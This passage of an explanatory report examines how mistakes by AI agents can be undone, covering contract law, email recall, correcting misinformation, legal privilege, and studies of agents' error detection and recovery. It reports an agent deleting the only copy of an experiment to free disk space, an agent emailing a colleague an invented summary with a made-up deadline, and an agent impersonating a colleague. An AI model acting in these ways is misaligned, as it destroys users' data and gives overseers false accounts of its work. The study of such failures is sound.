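In most US states, a party who alone was mistaken can cancel a contract only if the mistake was serious and that party did not bear the risk of it. In addition, the other side must have caused the mistake or had reason to know of it, or enforcing the contract must be grossly unfair. If a shop's AI agent ordered 1,000 lamps by mistake, the shop's best evidence would be its past orders. An order that large should have made the supplier suspicious if the shop had bought 100 lamps every month for three years. But a court might decide that the shop accepted the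 risk when it chose to let an agent order without a limit. The shop's chances also fall once the supplier has packed and shipped the lamps, because cancelling would no longer leave the supplier as it was before.

In 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting, which countries can use as a basis for their own legislation. By default, it treats a system's actions as those of the person who uses the system. However, the other side can't rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. Like Mance's approach, this rule doesn't require anyone to reconstruct a programmer's thoughts. It would help with a price 250 times too high, but it might not help with an order for 1,000 lamps, which an expanding shop could plausibly place.

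Reliance can also create a claim against the agent's owner. Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 in damages and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A lamp customer who turned down another offer because of the agent's email might make a similar argument, but the loss on a $20 lamp would rarely justify a lawsuit.

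### Who should bear the loss?

Supporters of finality argue that people need to know when money is theirs. In *Banque Worms*, the court said that a creditor who receives money it has a right to, without knowing of a mistake, should not have to wonder whether it can keep the money. If payers could reopen transactions freely, a careful recipient would have to leave money idle or investigate every payment. The payer can also usually prevent the mistake more easily. The shop can set a spending limit on its agent, while the supplier can't see how the agent is configured.

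Supporters of the mistaken party reply that some errors will happen however careful people are. Dickinson's *“Bank Error in Your Favor” Only Works in Monopoly* (2022) describes a brief in the Citibank appeal in which Robert Clarke, a former US bank regulator, argued that no amount of oversight or technology could rule out misdirected transfers while people were still involved. Dickinson, who drafted the brief, found five reported cases since 2014 of mistaken transfers worth hundreds of millions of dollars each. Letting recipients keep such sums seems a harsh penalty for a wrong setting, and it rewards people who did nothing to earn the money. In the Second Circuit's view, returning the money would leave Revlon's lenders exactly where their contract had put them.

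When the recipient still has the money and hasn't acted on it, returning it does them little harm, and the case for finality is weak. Once they have acted on it, someone has to bear a loss, and it seems fairer for the person whose agent made the mistake to bear it. The change of position defence reflects this distinction by reducing the claim only by what the recipient has lost. If the supplier has spent $600 packing lamps that the shop didn't want, the shop could cancel the order and pay the $600.

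This compromise works only if someone can measure the reliance. A supplier can produce a packing bill, but a trader who has made thousands of other trades because of a mistaken one may be unable to separate their effects. Fixed limits and short deadlines make more sense in such markets, even though they mean some mistaken parties recover nothing. Ordinary trade may become more like these markets as suppliers hand their decisions to agents. A supplier's agent that receives an order for 1,000 lamps could buy parts, book lorries and turn away other customers within a minute, and the shop might have to pay for all of it.

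## Can a message be taken back after people have read it?

Each of the 300 emails in which the shop's agent promised a lamp can be delivered, then read, then acted on or forwarded. A customer might turn down another lamp because of the promise, for instance. Deleting the email from the customer's mailbox solves the problem only if they haven't read it. Once they have read it, the shop has to persuade them that the promise was wrong.

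### Holding and deleting email

Gmail's Undo Send works by waiting a few seconds before sending an email, so that the user can cancel it. The wait is five seconds by default and 30 at most, according to *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* (Levine, 2023). After that, users can't recall the email, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. Someone also has to be watching the screen during those seconds, which people use agents largely to avoid.

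When a sender recalls an email in Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations, the service tries to delete it from each recipient's cloud mailbox, even if the recipient has read it. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives an average success rate of over 90%, compared with 40% for an older version that needed the recipient to have Outlook open. The new figure comes from Microsoft's own employees, and it counts deleted copies, so it doesn't show how many people had already read them.

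Until this year, recall worked only within one organisation. In July 2026, Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) announced that it would also work between organisations, with the rollout due to finish by early September. The receiving organisation has to turn the feature on and list the senders it trusts, so a shop can't recall a message it sent to a supplier that hasn't set this up.

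| Method | When it works | What defeats it |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail Undo Send | Within 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, depending on the user's setting | Noticing the mistake later |
| Gmail confidential mode | At any time, if the sender turned the mode on before sending | A screenshot, a photo or a copy made with another program |
| Deletion by a Gmail administrator | For mailboxes in the administrator's own domain, on some paid editions | A recipient outside the domain |
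| Exchange recall within an organisation | For 365 days by default; administrators can set any limit from five minutes to ten years | A copy forwarded by hand or by an inbox rule, a mailbox on the organisation's own servers, or a public folder |
| Exchange recall between organisations | If the recipient's organisation has listed the sender's | Any recipient who uses another email service |

The 365-day limit comes from Microsoft's *Exchange Online Message Recall Updates* (2024). The sender may delete the copy at any time during that year, but most of the harm from a mistaken email probably happens in the first day. The shop cannot recall messages sent to customers who use Gmail or Proton, as Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026) points out.

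In Gmail's confidential mode, the content never reaches the recipient's mailbox. According to Google's *Protect Gmail messages with confidential mode*, the recipient instead gets a link that the sender can disable later. An agent could use this for sensitive files, but it has to choose the mode before sending, when it doesn't yet know that the email is a mistake.

Even a successful recall can leave a copy. If the recipient's organisation is preserving a mailbox for a lawsuit, the recalled email will still turn up in a legal search. Recall can also confuse people who remember reading an email that has since disappeared. Since 2024, administrators have been able to notify recipients of a recall. This clears up the confusion, but recipients also learn that the sender wanted the email gone.

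### How soon people read and answer

Mass marketing emails give the sender the most time before people read them. Sinha, Vinay and Singh (2018), in *Modeling Time to Open of Emails with a Latent State*, tracked almost 32 million such emails, sent to about 2 million people over four weeks. Recipients opened only about 8% within ten days. Of those, they opened 43% within three hours, 57% within six and 74% within twelve.

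People waiting for a lamp would presumably open more than 8% of emails about it. Suppose 200 of the 300 customers eventually open theirs, at the same pace. After three hours, 86 have read the false promise, and after twelve hours, 148 have. A correction sent after three hours could reach the other 114 before they read the promise, or at least appear beside it in the inbox.

People read email faster when it comes from someone they know. *Evolution of Conversations in the Age of Email Overload* (Kooti, Aiello and colleagues, 2015) studied 2 million Yahoo Mail users who had agreed to take part in research. Half of the replies came within 47 minutes and more than 90% within a day, and the most common reply time was two minutes. The recipients must have read the messages even sooner. But the study covers only messages that got a reply, between pairs who had each sent the other at least five emails,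 so an email from a shop would probably wait longer to be read.

A sender can't conclude from a lack of replies that nobody has read a message. In *Characterizing and Predicting Enterprise Email Reply Behavior*, Yang, Dumais and colleagues (2017) analysed about 350,000 emails that started conversations at a technology company in 2000 and 2001. Only about 7% of those sent on weekdays got a reply. The median reply took less than an hour if the email was sent during the day, and more than seven hours if it was sent in the evening or at night. An owner who checks an agent's overnight messages at breakfast may therefore see them before many of the recipients do.

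Chat leaves less time than email to withdraw a message before it is read. Pielot, Vradi and Park (2018), in *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications*, logged 794,525 notifications on the phones of 278 Android users in Spain. The users opened the app in response to about 64% of notifications for individual chat messages but only 15% of those for email, though they may have read some of the email on a computer. They also noticed chat messages sooner. In 23% of cases, the app was already on the screen when an individual message arrived, so there was almost no time to withdraw it unread. If an agent can use either chat or email and the message isn't urgent, email is safer.

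The fastest times come from phishing exercises, in which organisations send their own staff fake scam emails as a test. According to Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report*, people who fell for these took a median of 21 seconds after opening the email to click the link, and another 28 seconds to enter their data. These figures show how quickly a person can act on a convincing message, but they are poor estimates for ordinary email. The messages are designed to make people hurry, timing starts only when someone opens the email, and the figures leave out everyone who ignored it.

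All of these data are from before personal agents became common. The times are probably shorter now because some agents read their owners' email.

### Acting before the correction arrives

At 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency management agency mistook a drill for a real attack and sent an alert to phones and broadcasters across the state. It warned of an incoming ballistic missile, told people to take shelter and said this was not a drill. The agency sent a correction to the same phones 38 minutes later.

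According to the Federal Communications Commission's 2018 report on the false alert, officials knew within about three minutes that there was no missile. The rest of the correction took roughly 35 of the 38 minutes. At 8:12 the agency cancelled the alert, but this only stopped it from reaching phones that had not yet received it. People who had already read it saw no change. The agency posted on Facebook and Twitter at 8:20, which helped those who happened to look there. It had no false-alarm message ready to send to phones, so its staff had to write one, and they also consulted federal officials about how to send it.

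Those minutes mattered because anyone who believed the alert had good reason to act without waiting for confirmation. Officials had previously told residents that they might have only 12 to 15 minutes between a warning and an impact. People abandoned their cars, hid in bathtubs and lowered children into storm drains. One man had a heart attack soon after phoning his children to say goodbye.

The correction let people leave their shelters and presumably prevented accidents that longer panic would have caused. It couldn't undo the heart attack or the goodbyes, and some of the fear outlasted it. In *This Is Not a Drill* (2020), the psychologists Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver analysed Twitter posts by people in Hawaii and found that among users who had seemed calmest before the alert, signs of anxiety took nearly two days to level off.

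The lamp emails are far less urgent, so a correction after 38 minutes would probably prevent most of the harm. The time available for a correction depends on how soon readers have a reason to act on the message. Most people who read "Your lamp will arrive next week" have no reason to do anything that day, as they would if the email said "Reply by noon to keep your place."

### What readers still believe after a correction

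Even people who read a correction and accept it may go on reasoning from the original mistake. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the best-known experiment, from Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), participants read a series of short reports about a warehouse fire, one at a time. An early report said cans of oil paint and gas cylinders had been stored in a closet where the fire began. A later one said the closet had been empty. Participants then answered questions the reports had not directly addressed, such as why the fire had been so intense.

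Many participants still mentioned the paint and gas after reading the correction. They drew on the false report more often than a control group that had never seen that report. Johnson and Seifert also found that participants relied on the paint and gas about equally whether they read the correction straight after the false report or near the end of the story. Participants relied on the paint and gas much less when the reports offered another cause, evidence of arson. A retraction alone had left the fire unexplained, and the false explanation still fitted.

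Estimates of how much false information still influences people after a correction vary widely. Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation in the Face of Correction* (2020). They found a slight influence on average, with a correlation of 0.05 on a scale where 0 means no influence and 1 the strongest possible. That is a difference of about 0.1 standard deviations between people who had seen the misinformation and its correction and people who had seen neither. An earlier meta-analysis, *Debunking* (2017), by Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues, found large differences of 0.75 to 1.06 standard deviations. The two drew on different sets of studies, so it is safer to conclude that some influence usually remains after a correction than to rely on either number.

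The two meta-analyses suggest which corrections work better. Walter and Tukachinsky found that a correction is more effective if it comes from the source of the original error and gives a coherent account of what happened, and less effective if people have seen the error repeatedly or if time has passed. The finding about time seems to conflict with Johnson and Seifert's, but their longest delay was only a few more reports in one sitting, so their result is weak evidence about delays of days. Chan and colleagues found that false information persisted more strongly when people had thought of their own reasons to believe it. A customer who has spent a week planning where to put the lamp is in a similar position.

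The wording of a correction seems to matter less than one might expect. In *Correction Format Has a Limited Role When Debunking Misinformation* (2021), Briony Swire-Thompson and colleagues compared corrections that stated the false claim first with ones that stated the truth first, and found little difference in how well they worked. The effects of corrections can also last. For *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking* (2021), Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood tested 22 fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced false beliefs by at least 0.59 points on a five-point scale, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later.

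For the shop, "Please ignore our previous email" is therefore a weak correction, because it leaves the customer wondering whether a lamp is coming. A better one would come from the same address and say that the shop's software emailed too many people, that the first 100 lamps are going to customers ahead of this one on the list, and that the next delivery is due in March. It should work better than corrections typically do in experiments, because these customers have a reason to remember whether they are getting a lamp, while the people in Johnson and Seifert's study had no stake in the fire.

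### Retracted papers

A correction also has to reach everyone who received the mistake, including people the sender doesn't know about. Scientific journals have long had this problem. When a journal retracts a paper, it marks its own copy and publishes a notice, but by then researchers have downloaded the paper, cited it and learned about it from other papers that cite it.

In *Continued Use of Retracted Papers* (2021), Tzu-Kun Hsiao and Jodi Schneider examined 13,252 passages in biomedical articles that cited a paper after its retraction. Only 722 of them, or 5.4%, acknowledged that the paper had been retracted. The other passages mostly cited the papers in the same way as passages written before the retraction.

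Schneider and colleagues followed a single case for longer in *Continued Post-Retraction Citation of a Fraudulent Clinical Trial Report* (2020). The report, on omega-3 supplements for patients with lung disease, appeared in 2005, and the journal retracted it in 2008 because the data were false. Schneider's team could read the relevant passage in 112 later articles that cited the report, and 107 of those didn't mention the retraction. Some were published more than ten years after the notice. Other articles then cited these, and in 23 cases may have repeated the false findings without citing the original report. The notice was hard to find, since only one of the eight databases the team tested reliably led to its full text.

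Retraction is slow partly because readers have to look for the notice, which nobody sends to each person who has downloaded the paper. The shop, by contrast, can write to all 300 of its customers, but it has no list of the people they forwarded the email to. It can ask customers to pass the correction on, but they have less reason to forward a correction than they had to forward a promise of lamps.

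### When the message was true

A correction can stop readers from basing future decisions on a false statement. It can't reverse decisions they have already made, though it may reach them in time to limit the loss. If the agent has revealed something true, such as a customer's medical details, a correction is no use because there is nothing false to correct. This is the main reason Waghmare and Sufi class disclosures as irreversible.

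The owner of leaked information can sometimes make it useless. A shop that leaks a password can change it, and a shop that leaks next week's prices can set new ones. But nobody can change a diagnosis or the advice a lawyer has already given. The remaining option then is to restrict what the reader may do with the information, and US courts have detailed rules for one such case.

Suppose the shop sues the lamp supplier, and each side has to give the other its relevant documents. The shop's agent sends the shop's documents and includes a memo in which the shop's lawyer says that the case is weak. The memo is privileged, so the supplier had no right to demand it. Under Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the shop keeps the privilege if the disclosure was inadvertent, the shop had taken reasonable steps to prevent it, and the shop promptly took reasonable steps to correct the mistake.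 A shop that let an agent send documents without any check could fail the second condition, even if it noticed the mistake quickly.

Once the shop notifies the supplier's lawyers that it claims the memo is privileged, Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires them to return, destroy or set aside the memo and every copy. If they dispute the claim, they can take the memo to the judge under seal, but they may not use or disclose it until the judge decides. If they have already passed it on, they must take reasonable steps to get it back. Unlike an email recall, these duties also cover forwarded and printed copies.

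Once the supplier's lawyers have read the shop's memo, nobody can make them forget that the shop expects to lose. Even if they don't quote the memo in court, they may hold out for a cheaper settlement, and it would be very hard to prove that the memo was the reason. In *Rico v. Mitsubishi Motors* (2007), a lawyer had obtained the other side's confidential notes, studied them, shared them with his expert witnesses and used them to question the opposing experts. Returning the notes would not have erased what the lawyers and their experts had learned, so the California Supreme Court upheld an order removing them from the case. Their clients had to start again with new lawyers and experts.

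The protection also depends on acting in time. In 2022, during a Texas lawsuit over the broadcaster Alex Jones's false claims about a school shooting, his lawyers accidentally sent the other side a copy of his phone's contents. When the opposing lawyer told them, they asked him to disregard the files but did not identify anything in them as privileged within the ten days that Texas rules allow. He then confronted Jones with messages from the phone in front of the jury.

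These rules apply to lawsuits, where a judge can punish people who ignore them. If the agent emails the same memo to one of the lamp customers, the rules don't require that customer to delete it. The shop can ask, and the customer may well agree, but the shop will have no way to check that the memo was deleted.

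## How soon are agents' errors noticed, and can agents repair them?

In tests, agents often carry on for a long time without noticing a mistake, and those that do notice usually still fail to repair it. In principle, an agent can correct its own mistake faster than anyone else, because it is already working when the mistake happens and can cancel an order or email a correction within seconds. If agents did this reliably, the shop could recover from most mistakes before the supplier had started packing the order.

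Any of the four parts of the correction time (noticing, diagnosing, authorising and carrying out the repair) can cause delay, and some may have to be repeated. In the lamp order, the bookkeeper might decide that the supplier has sent the wrong invoice and wait for a new one. The lorry would keep moving during the wait, and the diagnosis would have to start again when the same invoice came back.

### Why an error stays hidden

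*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to build a website inside a project folder. At step 2, its command to enter the folder failed without an error message, so the agent assumed it had worked and built the whole site in the wrong place. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to the project's history and Git showed an error saying there was no repository there. Every step in between had worked, because the agent could write web pages in either folder. Similarly, if an agent orders 1,000 lamps instead of 100, the supplier's confirmation looks normal.

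Zhao and colleagues tracked when errors occurred in 1,184 failed runs by older models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive error by step 7, but the first visible sign typically came around step 16. The median gap between the error and the point after which the agent never got back on course was one step, though about a fifth of the runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps.

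That point describes what the agent managed to do, and a more capable agent or a person might still have fixed the problem later. In the website run, that point came at step 6, but at step 23 a person could probably still have moved the finished files to the right folder in a minute, since nothing else had used them.

An early error also makes later ones more likely. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. In software tasks, 3% of the steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40% of those that followed a wrong one. Hard tasks probably explain part of this difference, because each of their steps is more likely to fail. But an agent can also reason correctly from a wrong result and still go wrong. In 84% of the failed software and computer-use runs,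 the final step looked correct on its own. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which accuracy never recovers after the first error, and recommends checking individual steps wherever checking takes little effort.

A second model could watch the agent, but general-purpose models are not yet good at this. Rahman and colleagues gave six of them complete records of failed runs. The best one identified the first mistake in 27% of software runs and 32% of computer-use runs. Zhao and colleagues tried a harder test, in which a model saw only the beginning of a run and had to judge whether the agent was already past recovery. Given only the task's name, the model identified 18% of the runs that were past recovery. Given the main requirements as well, it identified 29%. Without the requirement that the shop wanted 100 lamps, for example, a monitor has little reason to flag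 1,000. The model flagged fewer than 9% of failures before the agent was past recovery.

Rahman and colleagues trained a small model on the labelled runs, and it located mistakes better than much larger models. When they used it to pick the best of five attempts at each task, success on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. This method suits a test environment, where a discarded attempt does no harm, but a purchasing agent can't place five real orders and keep only the best one.

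In everyday use, errors can stay hidden for weeks. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 incidents over eight weeks in a personal assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs. The errors went unnoticed for 13 hours to 60 days. The system had more than 4,000 automated tests, but a person reading its output caught about 70% of the errors. In one case, a bug saved an error page where the system expected news, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wu studied only one system and included only incidents that had stayed hidden for a while, so these figures don't show how common such errors are.

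### Giving agents their own mistakes to fix

The most detailed test of whether agents can recover from their errors is *CUA-Recovery*, by Hu, Li and colleagues (2026). The tasks take place on a simulation of an office worker's computer with up to 17 applications, including email, banking and shopping. Hu and colleagues linked short tasks into longer ones, so that a result from one became an input to the next. Because they knew the correct value at every stage, they could trace each failure to its root cause, which is the earliest uncorrected action that kept the agent from completing the task.

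Researchers collected 619 failed runs by six agents. In one, the agent counted nine award categories in a document that listed ten, then ordered nine trophies. In another, GPT 5.5 was supposed to summarise a document but never opened it, and emailed a colleague an invented summary with a made-up deadline. Most root causes were errors of planning or perception like these. Only 19% were errors of execution, such as clicking the wrong button.

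The median delay between the root cause and the first explicit evidence of it was 17 steps. Such evidence appeared in 602 of the runs, and in 60% of those it first appeared at the final step. In those runs, the delay is the number of steps the agent had left after the root cause, so the median partly reflects how long the runs were. The same error might stay hidden longer in a longer task.

To test recovery, Hu and colleagues restored the computer to its state 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 steps after the root cause, which gave them 2,250 starting points. After repairing any unrelated earlier mistakes, they let the agent that had made the error continue, with its own history but no warning that anything was wrong. They ran each case three times, allowing the agent up to 100 more steps each time. The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attempts completed the whole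 task.

| Steps since the error | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 20.1 | 24.3 | 20.9 | 20.1 | 25.5 | 18.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 11.6 | 8.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 23.1 | 9.1 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 6.4 | 6.1 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| OpenCUA-72B | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
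| Cases, all agents | 602 | 443 | 373 | 328 | 273 | 231 |

No agent exceeded 25.5%, whereas GPT 5.5 completed 85% of the original short tasks when it started them afresh. The inherited error explains only part of that gap, because the linked tasks are longer and each agent retried only tasks it had already failed. The test is also hard by design, since the agent always takes over at or before the step where the error becomes explicit. It therefore measures how well agents find errors that are still largely hidden, and they might do better after a clear warning.

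The scores are also somewhat dated. Newer models, such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were available by July 2026, but Hu and colleagues did not test them as agents.

### Does recovery get harder with every step?

The table shows no steady decline in agents' chances of recovery as they keep working after a mistake. Kimi-K3 did twice as well after 20 steps as after none, and GPT 5.5 also did better. EvoCUA-32B comes closest to a steady decline.

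The columns also cover different sets of failures. A run that ended 12 steps after its error can't be tested at a delay of 15 steps, and neither can a run whose error had become explicit by then. The later columns therefore include only long runs whose errors stayed hidden, and these may be easier or harder to repair than the rest. A fairer comparison would use only failures that can be tested at every delay.

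Chance also affects the scores. GPT 5.5 failed so rarely that it supplied only 69 of the 2,250 cases, or fewer than 12 per column on average. A single case can therefore change one of its scores by about nine points, more than the difference between its results at 20 and 25 steps.

Still, all four agents that completed any tasks after 20 steps did worse after 25. Hu and colleagues suggest this is because the agents see only their 20 most recent screenshots. After 25 steps, the consequences of the error have spread and are easier to see, but the agents can no longer see the screenshot that shows its cause.

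The results for GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 fit this explanation. Both completed fewer tasks at 25 steps than at 20, and both recognised more errors. GPT 5.5 went from recognising 16% of errors to 21%, and Claude Opus 4.8 from 19% to 27%. But Kimi-K3 and EvoCUA-32B recognised fewer errors at 25 steps, so the explanation is plausible but not established. Running the same cases with 10 and 40 screenshots would test it directly.

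### Why noticing is not enough

Agents recognised at most 44% of their inherited errors, a rate Claude Opus 4.8 reached after five steps, where it completed no tasks. Averaged across the six agents, runs that recognised the error passed an automatic check of the final result 15.6% of the time, compared with 12.2% for the others. The benefit of noticing may be larger, because Hu and colleagues counted a run as recognising the error only if the agent questioned the earlier work soon after taking over. Agents often identified a problem but left the faulty data in place or repaired only some of its consequences.

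Feedback from the environment seems to help agents more than reflection does. Rahman and colleagues found that in software tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still completed 72% of the tasks, because failing tests and error messages steered them back. In computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed their first mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks. The two kinds of task differ in other ways, but this suggests that a shop would gain more from a system that rejects unusually large orders than from an agent that reflects on its work.

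An agent that notices a problem can still misdiagnose it. In 24% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent spent most of its remaining steps repairing the wrong problem. These attempts accounted for 39% of the steps that agents wasted after recovery was no longer possible. Successful repairs took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed ones, so an operator could treat a long repair as a rough signal to step in.

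*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of a mistaken belief. In a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply.

Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on that evidence in only 7 runs. An agent or a checking tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response fully removed the faulty information. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. The sample did not include runs in which agents repaired the error and succeeded, and an AI model assigned the labels,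 so the study is better evidence of how repairs fail than of how often they fail.

Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agents' memory to its state just before the error would have been enough to repair it in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the agents would probably have made the same mistake again.

### Training agents to recover

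Hu and colleagues also tried to teach an agent to recover from errors. They had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, one of the weaker agents in the test, continue from states that contained an error, with hints about what had gone wrong. If it kept failing, a stronger model stepped in. They kept 8,577 attempts that ended in a verified success, removed the hints and trained Qwen on the results.

On new failures by the original model, the trained version recognised 35% of errors on average, up from 20%. Its average score for partial completion rose from 5% to 16%. The practice in recovery seems to have mattered, because a version trained on ordinary successful runs of the same tasks recognised only 24% of errors. When it started the original short tasks afresh, the trained model completed 24.5% of them, up from 9.2%.

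Full recovery improved much less. When the model took over immediately after an error, training raised the share of tasks it completed from 1.2% to 4.7%. When it took over 20 or 25 steps later, it still completed none. The trained model could also repair other agents' failures, and it did so better than those agents when it took over early. On Kimi-K3's failures, it completed 16.6% of tasks immediately after the error, while Kimi-K3 completed 11.6%. After 20 steps, it completed 15.2% and Kimi-K3 completed 23.1%. This kind of training therefore seems most useful when something else, such as an automatic check, catches the error early.

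### Who approves the repair?

CUA-Recovery lets the agent change anything without asking for authorisation. With real files and accounts, this is dangerous because a repair can do more damage than the original problem. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project. It deleted the largest folder it could find, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, then finished the task, and the test scored the run as solved.

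Asking a person first helps only if the person reads the request. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In an experiment, 1,053 paid testers each received one clearly dangerous request among routine ones, and only 13.6% refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic checker blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers had less reason to be careful because they weren't working on their own projects. But the decline over a session suggests that frequent requests wear people out. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they may pay more attention to a single proposal for a whole repair than to a request for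 each command.

### How long agents run unattended

A user who is watching can notice an error before the agent finishes. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code worked for a median of about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The 99.9th percentile, which only one run in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell slightly.

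New users interrupted about 5% of these runs and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users also let the agent act without approving each step in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. Not every interruption means that a user noticed an error. About a third were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

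Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers sessions up to April 2026. Each user instruction set off about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. If errors in these sessions take as long to surface as those in Zhao and colleagues' tests, a user who checks after ten actions may often look just before the first sign of an error appears. The user's expertise also affects repair. When sessions ran into trouble, those with novice users still ended in at least partial success 60% of the time, compared with about 80% for users with intermediate or greater expertise.

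People may now be watching less closely. In August 2026, Anthropic made automatic checking the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. The agent no longer waits for a person to approve each action, which saves time but removes a chance for that person to notice a mistake. The 45-second median dates from before this change and covers only interactive coding sessions, in which a user is usually nearby. It is therefore weak evidence of how soon someone would notice an error by an agent that orders stock overnight.

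### From steps to minutes

Most of these experiments measure delays in steps, whereas payments settle and customers read email in seconds, minutes or hours. How long a step takes varies widely. In their computing estimates, Hu and colleagues allow about 10 minutes for GPT 5.5 to take 58 steps and about 70 minutes for Claude Opus 4.8 to take the same number. The median delay before an error became explicit was 17 steps, which at those speeds would take GPT 5.5 about 3 minutes and Claude Opus 4.8 about 20.

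These conversions are only illustrations, because the median combines all six agents and the speeds come from one test setup. For a proper conversion, researchers would need the time of each action and of the first evidence of the error in the same run, including any time the agent spent waiting for a website or a reply. They would also need to record when somebody read the evidence, got permission and completed the repair. To show whether the repair came soon enough, they would have to record when other people and programs first used the mistaken result.

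For the lamp order, even the 3-minute delay would be too long to cancel an instant payment or use Gmail's Undo Send. There would still be time to correct the emails before most customers opened them, if someone acted on the evidence immediately. If the agent finished at midnight and the owner read its report at 8 a.m., the eight-hour wait would delay the correction far more than the 17 steps.

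## What do usage data and real incidents show about recovery?

Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its customers' agents take are irreversible. This seems to conflict with the registry that Waghmare and Sufi compiled, in which 115 of the 203 tools that change something (57%) are labeled irreversible.

The two figures have different denominators. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls, so a tool that agents use a thousand times counts a thousand times. Waghmare and Sufi counted each tool once, and the 57% leaves out the 333 tools that only look things up.

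Suppose the shop's agent has ten tools. Six only read, two correct the shop's own records, one sends emails and one posts on the shop's public page. In a week the agent makes 500 calls: 460 look-ups, 36 corrections, three emails and one public post. Emails and public posts can't be undone, so half of the four tools that change something are irreversible, but only 4 of the 500 calls (0.8%) are. If irreversible calls required approval, the owner would get four requests that week. The high share of irreversible tools among those that change something is a reason for caution when adding new ones.

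Waghmare and Sufi also report a figure that falls in between. In 1,209 recorded test runs by an older model, with no attacks, their software would have asked a person for approval at 1,904 of 8,761 calls, or 22%. This is higher than Anthropic's figure partly because the software also asks about actions that someone could compensate for. The work was also different, since nearly half of the calls in Anthropic's sample were for software engineering, where agents read and edit a lot of files.

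Even 0.8% adds up over a long task. If every call had the same independent chance of being irreversible, a task of 10 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 8% of the time, and a task of 100 calls about 55% of the time:

1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.55

The real shares are probably lower, because irreversible calls are concentrated in certain agents. An agent that answers customers sends emails all day, while one that tidies code may never send any.

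### Who decided what was irreversible

Claude labelled Anthropic's sample by reading each call with the instructions and conversation before it and judging whether the action appeared irreversible. Privacy limits kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, although they checked the method against internal data where they could. They also couldn't tell real actions from tests, so a trade that an agent ordered, for example, may never have taken place.

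The sample covers one company's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, before Muse and Dots brought shopping agents to millions of people. Agents that buy things and write to strangers presumably take irreversible actions more often than coding agents do, so the figure could well be higher now.

The registry's labels are no more reliable. In an AI-assisted review, Sufi's ratings matched the draft for only 75 of 148 tools. Sufi rated 67 as harder to reverse and six as easier. Waghmare and Sufi also translated the hints that developers attach to their own tools into the same five classes. The resulting classes differed from the registry's for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare, and most of those were more cautious. There are no agreed correct labels to check either set against.

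Even with better labels, both counts would miss what happens after each call. Anthropic can't link the calls in its sample into sessions, so it can't follow what happened to a call's result. For example, Claude would probably have labeled the lamp agent's change to the stock record reversible, although within a day it could no longer be undone. The 0.8% therefore leaves out actions that become irreversible because somebody uses their results.

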